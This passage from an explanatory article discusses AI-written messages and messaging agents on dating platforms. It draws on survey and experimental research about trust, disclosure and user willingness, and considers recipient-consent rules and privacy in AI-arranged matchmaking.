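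A message used to give some idea of what its writer was like and how much effort they were willing to make. If an AI writes Carla's messages, Paul may think he and Carla share a sense of humour when the jokes came from the software. In interviews cited by Leshchikova and colleagues, people who discovered this reported feeling betrayed. Other research they cite found that readers trust a profile less if they merely suspect that AI wrote it, and that readers suspect some writers more than others. People who write their own profiles can therefore lose readers' trust because others use AI.

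Disclosure would solve much of this problem, but each sender has a reason to avoid it. In an experiment by Hoshino and colleagues, 3,552 people played economic games, and those who knew their opponent was a language model were less trusting, fair and cooperative. If Carla labels her AI-written messages and other women don't, she may get fewer replies than they do. A platform could remove this disadvantage by labelling all AI-written messages, but it can't detect text that users copy from a chatbot outside the app.

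A dating profile can include help from others and still be honest. In July 2026, Hinge introduced Friend's Take, which lets friends and relatives add text, photographs, voice notes or videos to a user's profile. The user reviews each contribution and can display up to three, according to SEXTECHGUIDE. Readers know that a friend supplied the material. A clearly labelled AI-written profile summary would be similar, but if an unlabelled AI answered Paul's questions as Carla, he wouldn't know that the answers came from an AI.

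### What people will delegate and accept

Leshchikova and colleagues analysed two surveys of people who use the dating platform Fledge.Love. In one, from late 2025, 2,617 people looked at mock-ups of an AI agent that messages a user's matches, and said how they would feel about using it and about getting messages from someone else's agent. Two of the four researchers work for the company behind the platform.

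People liked the idea of having their own agent much more than talking to someone else's. In the researchers' statistical model, an average of 38% of users would want to try their own agent, while 12% would talk to another person's. Including half of those who answered "might" raises the figures to 50% and 26%. About 41% of respondents were more willing to use an agent than to talk to one, while only 2% were more willing to talk to one than to use one. Around a quarter belonged to a group in which almost everyone would at least consider using an agent, but only one in ten would fully engage with one that contacted them.

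The other survey, of 2,894 people in spring 2026, asked about less intrusive features. About 80% were interested in an AI-written description of how they and a match might suit each other, and 79% in an AI summary of their personality test. Interest was lower, at 62%, for tips on what to write to a match. Respondents seem to object more to AI involvement in their conversations than to AI in general.

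Users were also more comfortable with two agents talking to each other than with someone else's agent talking to them. The researchers placed both reactions on a scale of openness to other people's agents, where the average user is at about 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. A user at −0.36 was as likely as not to enjoy watching two agents look for common interests, while a user at +0.32 was as likely as not to consider talking to someone's agent. Users may therefore resist paired agents less than one-sided ones, at least as a preliminary step.

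These are opinions about mock-ups from volunteers on one platform, nearly all of whom answered in Russian. The two main questions were also worded differently, and one described an agent that talks "while you are away", which may have made that agent sound more useful. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if users with agents contacted people at random. Only 4–13% of possible contacts would pair a sender willing to use an agent with a recipient willing to talk to it. When men's agents contacted women, 8% would lead to engagement, compared with 13% when women's agents contacted men. Since men already send most first messages, agents could send many more to women, who want them least.

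### Consent from both people

Because agents affect the recipient as much as the user, Leshchikova and colleagues argue that platforms should ask recipients for consent too. They estimate the effects of two possible rules. The first would allow people to have an agent only if they were willing to talk to other users' agents. This rule would exclude 65% of likely users and cut the number of successful agent contacts by about half. Most of the remaining agents' messages would still go to people who don't want them, so the rule wouldn't protect those recipients, although it seems fair.

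The alternative is to send agents' messages only to the quarter of users who are most open to them. Engagement would rise from 12% of contacts to 39%. When the researchers predicted openness without using the question about engagement, 38% of the top quarter and none of the bottom quarter said they would fully engage. Targeting messages this way respects people's wishes better, but it could overwhelm the receptive quarter, who would each get four times as many messages if agents sent the same total as before.

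Openness to agents was also highest among people who were upset that their matches had stalled. The researchers warn platforms against using the same prediction to sell agents to their unhappiest customers. The simplest approach would be to ask every user directly whether they accept messages from agents and treat a missing answer as a no.

Agreeing to an introduction is different from agreeing to be represented by software. When Carla accepts a date through Known, she agrees to meet one man. If Ditto simulates a thousand dates for a student, she may never learn what the simulation had her say or whom it had her reject. She could reasonably want to correct the simulated version of herself, or to stop the company from using it after she leaves.

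People also need to be able to refuse a match without embarrassment. The South China Morning Post reported that at one event organised by Known, guests received envelopes revealing whom the AI had paired them with. Saying no is harder when the other person is in the same room with their own envelope. Asking each person privately beforehand and keeping refusals secret would give both a real veto.
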